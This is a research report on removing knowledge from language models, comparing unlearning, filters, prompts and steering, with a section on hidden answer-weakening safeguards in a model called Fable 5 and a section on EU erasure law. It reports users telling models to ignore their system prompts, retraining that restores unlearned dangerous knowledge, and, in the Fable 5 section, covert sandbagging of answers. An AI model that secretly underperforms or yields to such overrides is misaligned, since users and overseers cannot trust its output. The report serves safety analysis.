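Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested simple prompts and filters on three existing unlearning benchmarks. They assumed that users could reach the model only through a company's API and would ask ordinary questions, with no jailbreaks.

Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Thaker and colleagues instead put an instruction before each question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the series. Over 300 questions, GPT-4 rated how familiar the model seemed with the books, from 0 to 5. The instruction halved the 7B model's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. A 13B model with the instruction scored lower than the 7B model after those 20 steps, though that comparison mixes the effects of the prompt and model size. The instruction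 also reduced the 7B model's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, while 120 steps of fine-tuning reduced it only to 55.7%.

On TOFU, the test with invented authors, an instruction of this kind changed nothing, so the researchers filtered the model's replies. One filter used GPT-4 to check whether a reply mentioned anyone on a list of names. With 20 authors to forget, it blocked 92.2% of the replies it should have, and the system still answered 99.5% of the other questions correctly. Llama-2-7B was a much worse filter. As the list grew from two authors to ten, the share of other questions answered correctly fell from 75.3% to 9.9%. Training a small classifier on top of Llama mostly fixed this.

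WMDP tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and an output filter can't judge a one-letter answer, so the researchers filtered the questions instead. They also tried a prompt, "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly". The filter prompted Llama-2-7B to judge whether a question concerned biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question on those subjects was unsuitable, the system prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. SSD, in the table, is an unlearning method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set.

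| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |

RMU clearly beat the filter on biology and cybersecurity. With the filter on, the model still gave about three-quarters as many correct biology answers as it did with no protection. But RMU had no effect on chemistry, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the filter lowered it only to 48.2%.

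Thaker and colleagues offer the guardrails as a check that any new unlearning method should pass, but they don't claim that guardrails solve the problem. They think prompts may be easier to jailbreak because the knowledge is still in the weights, and filters may get worse as the list of forbidden items grows. They also ask for metrics that distinguish guardrails from changes to the weights.

### Corrupting the question

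*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much stronger filter, ECO. A small classifier estimates the probability that a question is about the forbidden topic. If the probability passes a threshold, the system adds noise to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. Corrupting only the first number in each list is enough. Refusing would be simpler, but the researchers wanted to imitate a model that had never learned the material, and such a model would probably guess.

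They set the strength of the noise, σ, by trying slightly more and slightly less of it:

σ_new = σ − η · [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / (2μ).

d is the gap between the model's scores and those expected of a model without the knowledge, μ is the size of the trial change, and η controls how far σ moves. On WMDP, the target can simply be 25%, the score from guessing.

ECO lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score on WMDP from 64.2% to 24.7% without changing its MMLU score. RMU lowered the biology score to 29.7% and the MMLU score by 1.4 points. When the researchers targeted economics, law and physics, RMU cut accuracy on the neighboring subject of jurisprudence from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO didn't change it. ECO worked with the same noise setting on 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters.

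The researchers tuned the noise to produce a score close to 25%, so that score is less impressive than it looks. The hard part is the classifier, and the first version of the WMDP classifier had learned a shortcut. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that the testing software put a line naming the subject before every question, and that the harmless subjects generally had "college" in their names. Without that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The figures above come from Liu and colleagues' later version, in which they trained the classifier on synthetic questions and none of the real ones.

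*GUARD* (2025) blocks forbidden content as the model generates it, and its baselines include prompts, output filters, gradient ascent and NPO. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of research ideas from people and language models, describes a project in which a filter made of several GPT-4 sessions beat RMU throughout WMDP. That comparison is probably unreliable, because RMU barely lowered the cybersecurity score in the project, from 49.5% to 48.3%, while two other groups got it down to about 28%. The 2026 ConceptGuard results, in which training a model to refuse beat every unlearning method, are better evidence that simple approaches remain competitive.

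### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to carry out an ordinary instruction while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and combined the grades as

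score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore gets no credit for mentioning the bridge in a nonsensical sentence.

Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894, followed by the best fine-tuning method at 0.741, ordinary steering vectors at 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features at 0.165. When the task was to detect a concept in a text, the same vectors scored 0.942, slightly ahead of prompting at 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits company practice, since companies mostly read activations without changing them.

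Bad labels caused part of the autoencoders' poor results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to concepts using labeled posts from Stack Exchange. Steering with those features then worked about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to follow prompts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research.

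Other steering methods have since caught up on this test. These scores are for layer 20 of each model:

| Method | Published | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector | January 2025 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | January 2025 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, a vector trained on preferences | May 2025 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| PSR, trained to imitate prompting | May 2026 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
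| Prompt | n/a | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The last improvement came from studying what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their method lets the activations h set the strength of the push:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b).

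Training sets v, w and b so that the steered activations match those a successful prompt would produce. On the 2B model, the gain came with noticeably less relevant answers. The method also did worse than prompting on a test of formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions when prompted, at most 71.9% when steered, and 93.1% when prompted and steered together.

A newer steering method, from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tried, though prompting still did better on AxBench. So on small models, steering can now compete with prompting. Its side effects are less clear. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for them only through fluency and instruction-following. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also points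 out that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow because they come from autoencoder features.

AxBench mostly measures how well a method adds a concept, but companies usually want to remove one. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced RePS, also tested suppression. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a prompt suppressed concepts better than steering did, scoring 1.258 to steering's 1.031 on the same scale of 0 to 2. The researchers then tested 20 rules much like those a company might write, with users telling the model to ignore its system prompt. The prompt scored 0.275 and the steering vector scored 0.734. Prompts were easier to override on larger models, apparently because a model that follows instructions well also follows the user's instruction to ignore the company's.

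This is the best evidence that steering can do something a prompt can't. However, the study didn't include an output filter, and telling the main model to ignore its instructions doesn't switch off a separate classifier.

### Small changes that alter the result

Thaker, Hu and colleagues examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their methods on separate sets of "forget" and "retain" questions. A method can do well on such a test just by telling the two sets apart. On the TOFU benchmark, a program that refuses whenever it finds the full name of an author to be forgotten scores between 99.7% and 100%. This works because each question and its answer, taken together, contain the author's full name, which real questions about a person often leave out.

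Their most striking example is RMU, which had seemed to lower a model's general-knowledge score by only about a point. The researchers replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material RMU was meant to erase. Without RMU, the model generally did slightly better on the altered questions than on the originals. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse.

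Filters can fail in a similar way. When the researchers joined a TOFU question about a forgotten author to one about a remembered author, ECO often treated the whole message as forbidden and lost the harmless answer, and at other times it let both answers through. Gradient ascent looks crude on the standard test, and its harmless answers were worse to begin with, but their quality stayed about the same when the questions were joined.

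### What a tie leaves open

Unlearning may still be useful despite these results. A benchmark that scores only a model's outputs can't measure removal from the weights, so a filter and a perfect deletion could get the same score. That may be fair for a model behind an API. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues add that deleting someone's data from a newer version of a model doesn't remove it from old weights the company has already published.

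With a new open-weight release, by contrast, users can run the model without the company's filter, and its WMDP score then returns to its original level with no attack needed. Unlearning may survive release, depending on the method. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, RMU and the best new combination had similar biology scores before retraining, which restored much of the knowledge only in the RMU model. The usual benchmark would have shown almost none of that difference.

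Yoon and colleagues suggest another test that is hard to pass on output scores alone. Researchers add poisoned examples to the training data that teach the model a bad behavior but no particular text to recite, then use an unlearning method to try to remove the examples' influence. A filter that looks for the poisoned text would catch little. In the research Yoon and colleagues cite, existing unlearning methods also often failed to remove the behavior.

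### Comparisons nobody has published

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of comparisons on very large models. Liu and colleagues ran ECO on a 236-billion-parameter model, but at that size they compared it only with a prompt. Their largest comparison with RMU used a 47-billion-parameter model, and the steering studies stopped at 27 billion. Outsiders can't change the weights of a closed model, and no company appears to have published such a comparison on its own.

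The filters in these studies are also weak by current standards. A Llama-2-7B model answering one or two questions about each message is a poor substitute for a classifier trained on thousands of examples and tested by paid attackers. A fair comparison would give the same attackers equal time against a production classifier and against a model that has unlearned the topic. It would also test both defenses together, since a company could use unlearning as a backup for its classifier.

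Real traffic would also change the comparison. RMU's one-point loss on MMLU means ten more wrong answers per thousand questions, while Anthropic's latest classifiers refused about one exchange in two thousand. The two figures measure different things, but MMLU is too small to reliably detect the error rates that companies now argue about. It has only about 14,000 questions, so a difference of one in two thousand would be about seven questions.

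Model editing is largely missing from these comparisons. None of these studies tests ROME or MEMIT against a correction in the system prompt, and none measures how many corrections a prompt can hold before the model starts to ignore some.

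## Which published methods have companies adopted, and why not the others?

Without a fair comparison on a leading commercial model, the best evidence of what works in practice is which methods developers choose. The table covers the large companies' products and two open-weight models with unusual training methods: Apertus, a Swiss model described in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), and Google's VaultGemma, described in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025).

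| Method | First published | Documented use in a released model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 2016 | Safeguards for Gemini and GPT-5.6 | Kramár and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 2025 | Safeguards for Claude | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Filtering of pretraining data | No single paper | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| Deliberative alignment | 2024 | OpenAI's o-series | OpenAI |
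| Safe completions | 2025 | GPT-5 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Inoculation prompting | 2025 | Training of Claude | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Goldfish loss | 2024 | Apertus | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Differentially private training | 2016 | VaultGemma | Sinha and colleagues |
| Steering vectors | 2022 | Named among Fable 5's hidden safeguards, withdrawn within days | thezvi |
| Unlearning of a trained model (NPO, RMU) | 2024 | None found | Gray and Smith |
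| Weight editing (ROME) | 2022 | None found | Gray and Smith |

Nearly all the adopted methods either shape a model during training or monitor it from outside while it runs. The two methods with no documented use both change the weights of a finished model. Some of the adopted methods were also easy to bring into products. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment and safe completions itself and had already used them on its own models when it published them.

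### Skipping words to prevent recitation

Language models sometimes recite long passages from their training data, which can infringe copyright or expose private details. The Goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), makes this harder by leaving gaps in what the model learns. Ordinary training counts the model's error on every token. The Goldfish loss counts only some of them:

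L = −(1 / Σ_t G_t) · Σ_t G_t · log p(x_t | x_<t).

Here p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model gives to token x_t given the preceding tokens, and G_t is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other. A hash, a fixed calculation on the preceding tokens, determines which tokens to skip, so training skips the same ones each time a passage appears. To reproduce the passage later, the model has to predict each skipped token without having been trained on it there, and a wrong prediction tends to make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

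If training skips 2% of tokens, a 500-token passage has about ten gaps. A model that predicts each missing token correctly half the time will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method at that rate on models with up to 8 billion parameters. After 128 exposures to the same passages, the ordinary 8B model reproduced most of them almost perfectly, with an overlap score above 0.95 out of 1. Models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on general benchmarks.

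Apertus uses the method at a much larger scale, with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and later prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of each. The average overlap between the models' output and the original text was about 0.18, no higher than for books the models had never seen.

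However, 22 of the 10,672 test passages scored 0.7 or more. All came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appeared on many web pages in the training data. A hash of the previous 50 tokens determines whether training skips a token, so an extra line break in one copy changes which tokens are skipped, and the model can learn from that copy the tokens skipped in another. A bestseller that circulates in many pirated editions could have the same problem.

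The Goldfish loss does little beyond preventing a model from reciting its training text, so the model can still summarize a novel or explain a dangerous procedure in its own words. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, because further training could undo the resistance. They left it to whoever runs the model to block jailbreaks with guardrails.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

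Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the finished model. VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, is the largest open-weight language model that anyone had trained this way from the start when Google released it. At each training step, the method computes a separate gradient g_i for each of B sequences of text, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds random noise:

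g = (1/B) · [Σ_i g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise].

The limit prevents an unusual sequence from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. The noise doesn't grow with the batch size B, so a larger batch dilutes it. Sinha and colleagues therefore used about 518,000 sequences per step.

The resulting guarantee has ε = 2 and a negligible δ for any one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so no test could come out positive on VaultGemma more than about 7.4 times (e²) as often as on a model trained without that sequence. Researchers define approximate unlearning with the same kind of bound. If someone asked Google to delete a single sequence, it could leave the model unchanged and still meet the definition at ε = 2.

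That is a weak bound, and it gets much weaker with repetition. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For seven sequences the bound is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which guarantees practically nothing. (The Goldfish loss handles exact repeats better, because it skips the same tokens every time.)

VaultGemma did better than the bound requires. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

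VaultGemma was much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it made more false statements. In answers about science, 39.5% of VaultGemma's factual claims were correct on average, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training recipe, so privacy may account for only part of these gaps.

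Public universities and a national supercomputing center built Apertus, and Google released VaultGemma mainly to help researchers, so neither model is a typical commercial product. The two models show that both methods can work in a complete training run, but not that a company would accept the drawbacks of differential privacy in a model it sells.

### Looking for unlearned models in products

No system card, technical report or company announcement consulted for this report describes the use of a published unlearning or weight-editing algorithm in a commercial product. IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content* describes the closest case, a demonstration in which Microsoft researchers made Llama-2-7b unlearn the Harry Potter books and posted the result on Hugging Face for others to examine. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model called him "a British actor,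 writer, and director".

IBM and Google have also worked on unlearning, so companies know about it. But companies disclose little about training in their system cards, and the experts at the July 2025 roundtable ruled out only routine use, so the lack of a documented case doesn't prove that nobody uses it.

The boundary between unlearning and ordinary training is also blurred. Reinforcement learning makes low-scoring answers less probable, much as gradient ascent makes the text in a forget set less probable. A company that penalizes a model for revealing phone numbers is doing something close to unlearning, even if it doesn't use that term.

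Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a selective change on their own. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed one that affected about three in 10,000 requests.

### The hidden safeguards in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a system card. Page 13 described safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. These safeguards would weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user, whereas its other new safeguards openly switched to Opus 4.8.

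*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording of Anthropic's plan to use "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, which a system can load for some requests but not others. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

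The company said it worried about helping rivals with weaker safety measures develop AI faster. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the customers most likely to do so were also the most likely to ignore the terms.

The protests began within hours, and Goldman (2026) reports several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI companies had exaggerated safety risks to protect their market position. Academics also worried that they couldn't reliably benchmark a model that might secretly be doing worse than it could, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable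 is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, raised the most detailed objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, even with oversensitive filters, but not that a model could get worse in his own field without Anthropic telling him. He also asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier and a fallback for AI research, as it did for the other subjects.

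Late on Wednesday, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, users would see a notice each time, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because users can probe it to learn what triggers it. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives, and Anthropic had chosen a hidden one because it wanted to release the model quickly. It called this "the wrong tradeoff," apologized, and warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

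There is a good security argument for hiding downgrades. As thezvi points out, attackers can learn from a notice exactly which wordings get through, so a company that shows one has to block a much wider range of requests. But he still thinks hiding them was the worse choice, because even if only 0.03% of requests are affected, far more users will wonder about theirs whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. He would rather have open downgrades, even if they happened ten times as often.

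Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that users can't tell what a running system will do from documents about how a company trains its model. Under Claude's constitution, the model should help as well as it can or be open about falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Anthropic trained Claude toward that standard, then added a system that worked against it. Forethought adds that a company could apply hidden changes to one political party or even one person, that outsiders would find this very hard to detect, and that governments might pressure companies to do it. It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind and publish a "system spec" covering the whole product.

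Every AI company already uses ordinary training to inhibit some answers in ways users can't see, as thezvi also notes in reply to this concern. But training applies to every customer, so an outside tester can find its effects by asking questions. A tester can't detect a conditional change unless a request triggers it. The concern therefore applies as much to hidden prompts as to steering, and it mostly disappears when the system announces the change.

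Anthropic's explanation doesn't suggest that the methods had failed technically. According to its system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company called apparent distress in its measurements of the model. Anthropic reports that the launched version didn't increase those signs of distress. But it hasn't published how much the safeguards weakened answers about AI development, what else they affected, or which of the three methods it used. The episode shows that the company considered steering and small weight changes usable in a product, but outsiders still know very little about how well they worked.

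Steering seems a poor fit for blocking because a steered model can give a slightly worse answer that looks normal. This is useful against an attacker but unacceptable to everyone else. Once the company has to disclose the change, it might as well send the request to a weaker model whose behavior it has already tested.

### Why companies leave the weights alone

There are at least nine plausible explanations for why products lack unlearning and editing. Some come from people who were asked about it or study it closely, and the rest are inferences from what companies do.

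| Explanation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Damage to other abilities | Documented: Gray and Smith; IBM |
| Cost, and the difficulty of finding all the data | Documented: Gray and Smith |
| Methods that are immature and don't scale | Documented: IBM |
| Difficulty of proving deletion | Partly documented: IBM cites poor evaluation tools |
| Weak removal | Inferred from research results |
| Slow correction | Inferred from how companies fix problems |
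| Cost of re-testing a changed model | Inferred from the scale of safety testing |
| Different permissions for different customers | Inferred from how companies sell their models |
| Little need while the company holds the weights | Inferred from which developers act earlier |

Even the documented reasons call for some caution. The roundtable's experts were mostly academics describing what they believed developers were thinking. Nathalie Baracaldo, a senior research scientist at IBM, gave a more direct account. She said unlearning isn't widely used because the methods "are still in their infancy and they don't yet scale well". The article quoting her uses examples from the time of Llama 2, so her assessment may not apply to the newest methods, but Lizzo and Heck still listed scaling to very large models among the open problems in January 2026.

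**Damage to other abilities** is a well-supported explanation. The roundtable's experts said that information in a model is "tangled up", so removing knowledge of bioweapons might weaken its general science or even its essay writing. IBM calls this problem catastrophic forgetting. For example, models treated with RMU scored much lower when a single virus name appeared among the answer choices. But recent combinations of methods have lowered small models' general-knowledge scores by less than a point, so this explanation may be getting weaker.

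Filters have side effects too. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of ordinary coding tasks, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in 20.9% of attempts, and it scored 84.3% against 88.0% for Mythos 5. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interruptions. A company might still prefer these side effects to damage from unlearning, which may go unnoticed until someone asks a question that it affects. The company can count a filter's side effects, reduce them by retraining a classifier, and turn them off for a trusted customer.

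Cost is a weaker reason than it seems for not adopting approximate methods. Baracaldo's team reduced the toxicity score of a Llama model from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds without lowering its accuracy on other tasks. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and so is finding the data to remove. Gray and Smith give the example of a home address, which people write in many ways. A company could train a classifier to find every passage from one Harry Potter book in its training data, but doing the same for every copyrighted book would be much harder. The experts also discussed saving up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining, but doubted that companies would do this, partly because removing a lot of data at once might make the new model worse, and partly because companies may increasingly update old base models instead of training new ones.

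Weak removal alone can't be the main reason companies haven't adopted unlearning, because they use filters, which remove nothing from the model. A filter only needs to stop most attempts, but an unlearning method is supposed to remove the skill itself. Training on ten harmless examples undid most of RMU's effect, so a company that announced it had deleted a dangerous skill could be embarrassed within days by someone restoring it.

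A related problem is that **deletion is hard to prove**. The roundtable's experts noted that the right test depends on the purpose. For copyright, it might be whether the model recites a text, and for privacy, whether it reveals a fact in any wording. Either test gives a percentage, not a yes or no. Tests of a filter also give a percentage, but that is enough because the company only has to show how often the filter works. It is unclear whether this problem has deterred any company, since it matters mainly if a customer, court or regulator demands proof.

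**Speed** is one reason to use prompts and classifiers. Unlearning takes longer, though more because the result has to be checked than because the algorithm is slow to run. Anthropic first addressed Fable 5's weaker responses about self-harm through the system prompt and left the change to training for future releases. xAI also fixed Grok through its prompt. These cases show what companies use when they need a quick fix, but they don't explain why a company wouldn't follow it with unlearning later.

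The need to re-test a model after changing it is a good reason not to edit it every week, but it doesn't justify never editing it. The evaluations of Mythos 5 included trials in which five teams of three people tried to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help, a 16-hour exercise with specialist biologists, and about 2,880 automated investigations of its behavior. Anthropic tests the final version of a model unless it notes otherwise, so changing the weights afterward would cast doubt on some of those results. But the company released new Mythos-class models in June, September and November 2026 and had to test each of them anyway, so it could have applied unlearning before those tests with little extra testing.

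Perhaps the most important explanation is that a company that keeps its weights private has **little need** for removal. Its users can't switch off the filters or retrain the model at will. If this is right, developers of open-weight models should be the ones that change what a model learns, and to some extent they are. Apertus, VaultGemma and gpt-oss are all open-weight, and their developers all took unusual or extra steps with the training data or the training itself. (Companies with private models filter their data too, so the contrast isn't complete.)

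Yet none of those three developers reported unlearning a finished model either. They can't rely on filters after release, and they give everyone the same weights, so the explanations about private weights and customer permissions don't apply to them. Weak removal and side effects are therefore more likely reasons. A developer that controls the training data can also get a more durable result by filtering that data, and then has less reason to repair the model afterward.

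Private weights can also be stolen. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Unlearning could reduce what a thief gains, but only if the company didn't also keep a version with those capabilities for its vetted customers.

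### Three groups of biology customers

Removal is much more complicated when customers have different **permissions**. Suppose a company serves three groups who ask about biology. Members of the public ask about symptoms and schoolwork, professional biologists need help with experiments and drug development, and a small group of vetted virologists needs help with dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines against them. The company can use one model with three sets of classifier rules, or it can keep the full model for the virologists and use unlearning to make two more versions for the other groups.

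| | One model with switchable classifiers | Separately unlearned models |
|---|---|---|
| Models to run | 1 | 3 |
| Full safety tests at release | 1 | 3 |
| Changing the rules for one group | Retrain and check a classifier | Repeat the unlearning and test that model again |
| Promoting a customer to another group | Change an account setting | Move the customer to another model |
| What a jailbreak of the public product can reach | Everything the model knows | Whatever survived unlearning |
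| What a thief can take | The full model | The full model, or a weaker one if the thief gets the wrong copy |

If the company changes the public's rules three times and the biologists' rules once before its next release, it must run four rounds of checks on the classifiers and one full safety test on the model. With a separate unlearned model for each group, it must run three full tests at release and four more afterward. It must also keep three large models loaded on its servers, including one for the virologists, who may send very few requests.

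These numbers are invented, but the products suggest that companies face a similar choice. Fable and Mythos share one set of weights. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that most researchers in biology and chemistry must use Opus-class models for now, because Fable blocks professional biology and drug development. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a program that will give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. So the middle group gets a generally weaker model that Anthropic already had, rather than a version of Mythos with some of its biology removed.

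A company can maintain different weights for one group of customers when the business justifies it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for life scientists. But scientists have a reason to pay for that model because OpenAI made it more helpful with biology, whereas few customers would pay for a model with knowledge removed.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning could be a compromise. The company could keep one main model and load a small set of extra weights for each group, as Anthropic proposed to do for some requests to Fable 5. This would be cheaper than running three models. But the main weights would still contain all the knowledge. The extra weights would only suppress it, and someone who stole the model could run it without them.

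Unlearning makes the most sense for the public version of a model, with classifiers still in place. An attacker who got past the classifiers would reach a model with less knowledge of virology. The company would have only two versions to test, but it would have to make sure that unlearning didn't also damage answers about lab results and symptoms. Such damage would probably be harder to repair than Fable 5's overly broad classifier was.

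## Does the law demand removal from the model, or is blocking enough?

A company may have a legal duty to remove something from a model even if it sees no technical need to, depending on which law applies. European safety rules list filters among the acceptable safeguards, and US music publishers accepted filters in a partial agreement with Anthropic. European privacy regulators haven't decided whether a filter satisfies a person's right to erasure. A Munich court has ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which a filter would leave in place. US regulators have made several companies delete whole models.

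### False statements about real people

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions, for instance where the company needs the data to exercise freedom of expression. Article 16 gives them a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Under the duty of accuracy in Article 5, the company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. It is unclear which steps are reasonable for a language model.

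Blocking has a good precedent. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Google, that people could make a search engine drop certain links from search results for their name. The pages stayed online, and Google could still show them in other searches. However, Google was only linking to pages that other people had written, whereas an AI company's own product generates the false statement.

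The Austrian privacy group noyb brought the issue to regulators in April 2024, with a complaint on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as the group's founder, Max Schrems, and reported that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him. When he asked OpenAI to stop this, the company told him it was impossible. By noyb's account, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by also blocking everything else about him. An exact-match filter does have this limitation. A classifier could flag only statements about his birthday, but it would need the correct date to let true ones through.

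A second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway, concerns a man with no public role who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but his hometown and the number of his sons were right. OpenAI sent a standard reply to his complaint. noyb accepts that a newer version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, may be less likely to repeat the story.

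noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about him. A filter alone wouldn't meet that request. But fine-tuning might only teach the model not to tell the story, and OpenAI may have little else to remove, since the story was probably never in the training data. noyb has also argued that companies can't just hide false information from users while they go on processing it internally. That argument is stronger when a model has memorized a false claim from a document than when it makes one up, because an invented claim may not exist anywhere until the model writes it.

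It isn't settled whether the accuracy rule even covers invented statements. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, argues that whether such a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The Norwegian story would probably count as personal data, since ChatGPT presented it as fact and mixed it with true details.

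Neither complaint has produced a published decision. The Austrian regulator concluded that it was not solely responsible for the first, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed that complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The Irish regulator has also led the Norwegian case since June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

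Italy's regulator has come closest to an answer. In April 2023, after temporarily restricting ChatGPT, it told OpenAI to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have them erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said correction was impossible for the time being and offered erasure instead. The regulator accepted this and let ChatGPT return, but it didn't specify whether erasure meant changing the model, so whether a filter counts as erasure remains undecided.

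### When the model itself contains personal data

The right to erasure would have little to do with a model's weights if they contained no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, considered whether weights contain such data at Ireland's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that this depends on the model. A model built to imitate one person's voice, for example, always contains personal data. Other models may have "absorbed" such data into their weights even if nobody intended it.

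Such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training data is insignificant, both by extracting it directly from the model and by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use, including its cost and the time it would take.

A filter can help with the second test but not the first. The EDPB notes that measures applied to outputs may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. It also expects regulators to consider unintended disclosure, so keeping the weights private reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee that the model passes. A regulator may reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can query. An open-weight model should face the hardest version of the test, because anyone can try to extract data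 from it.

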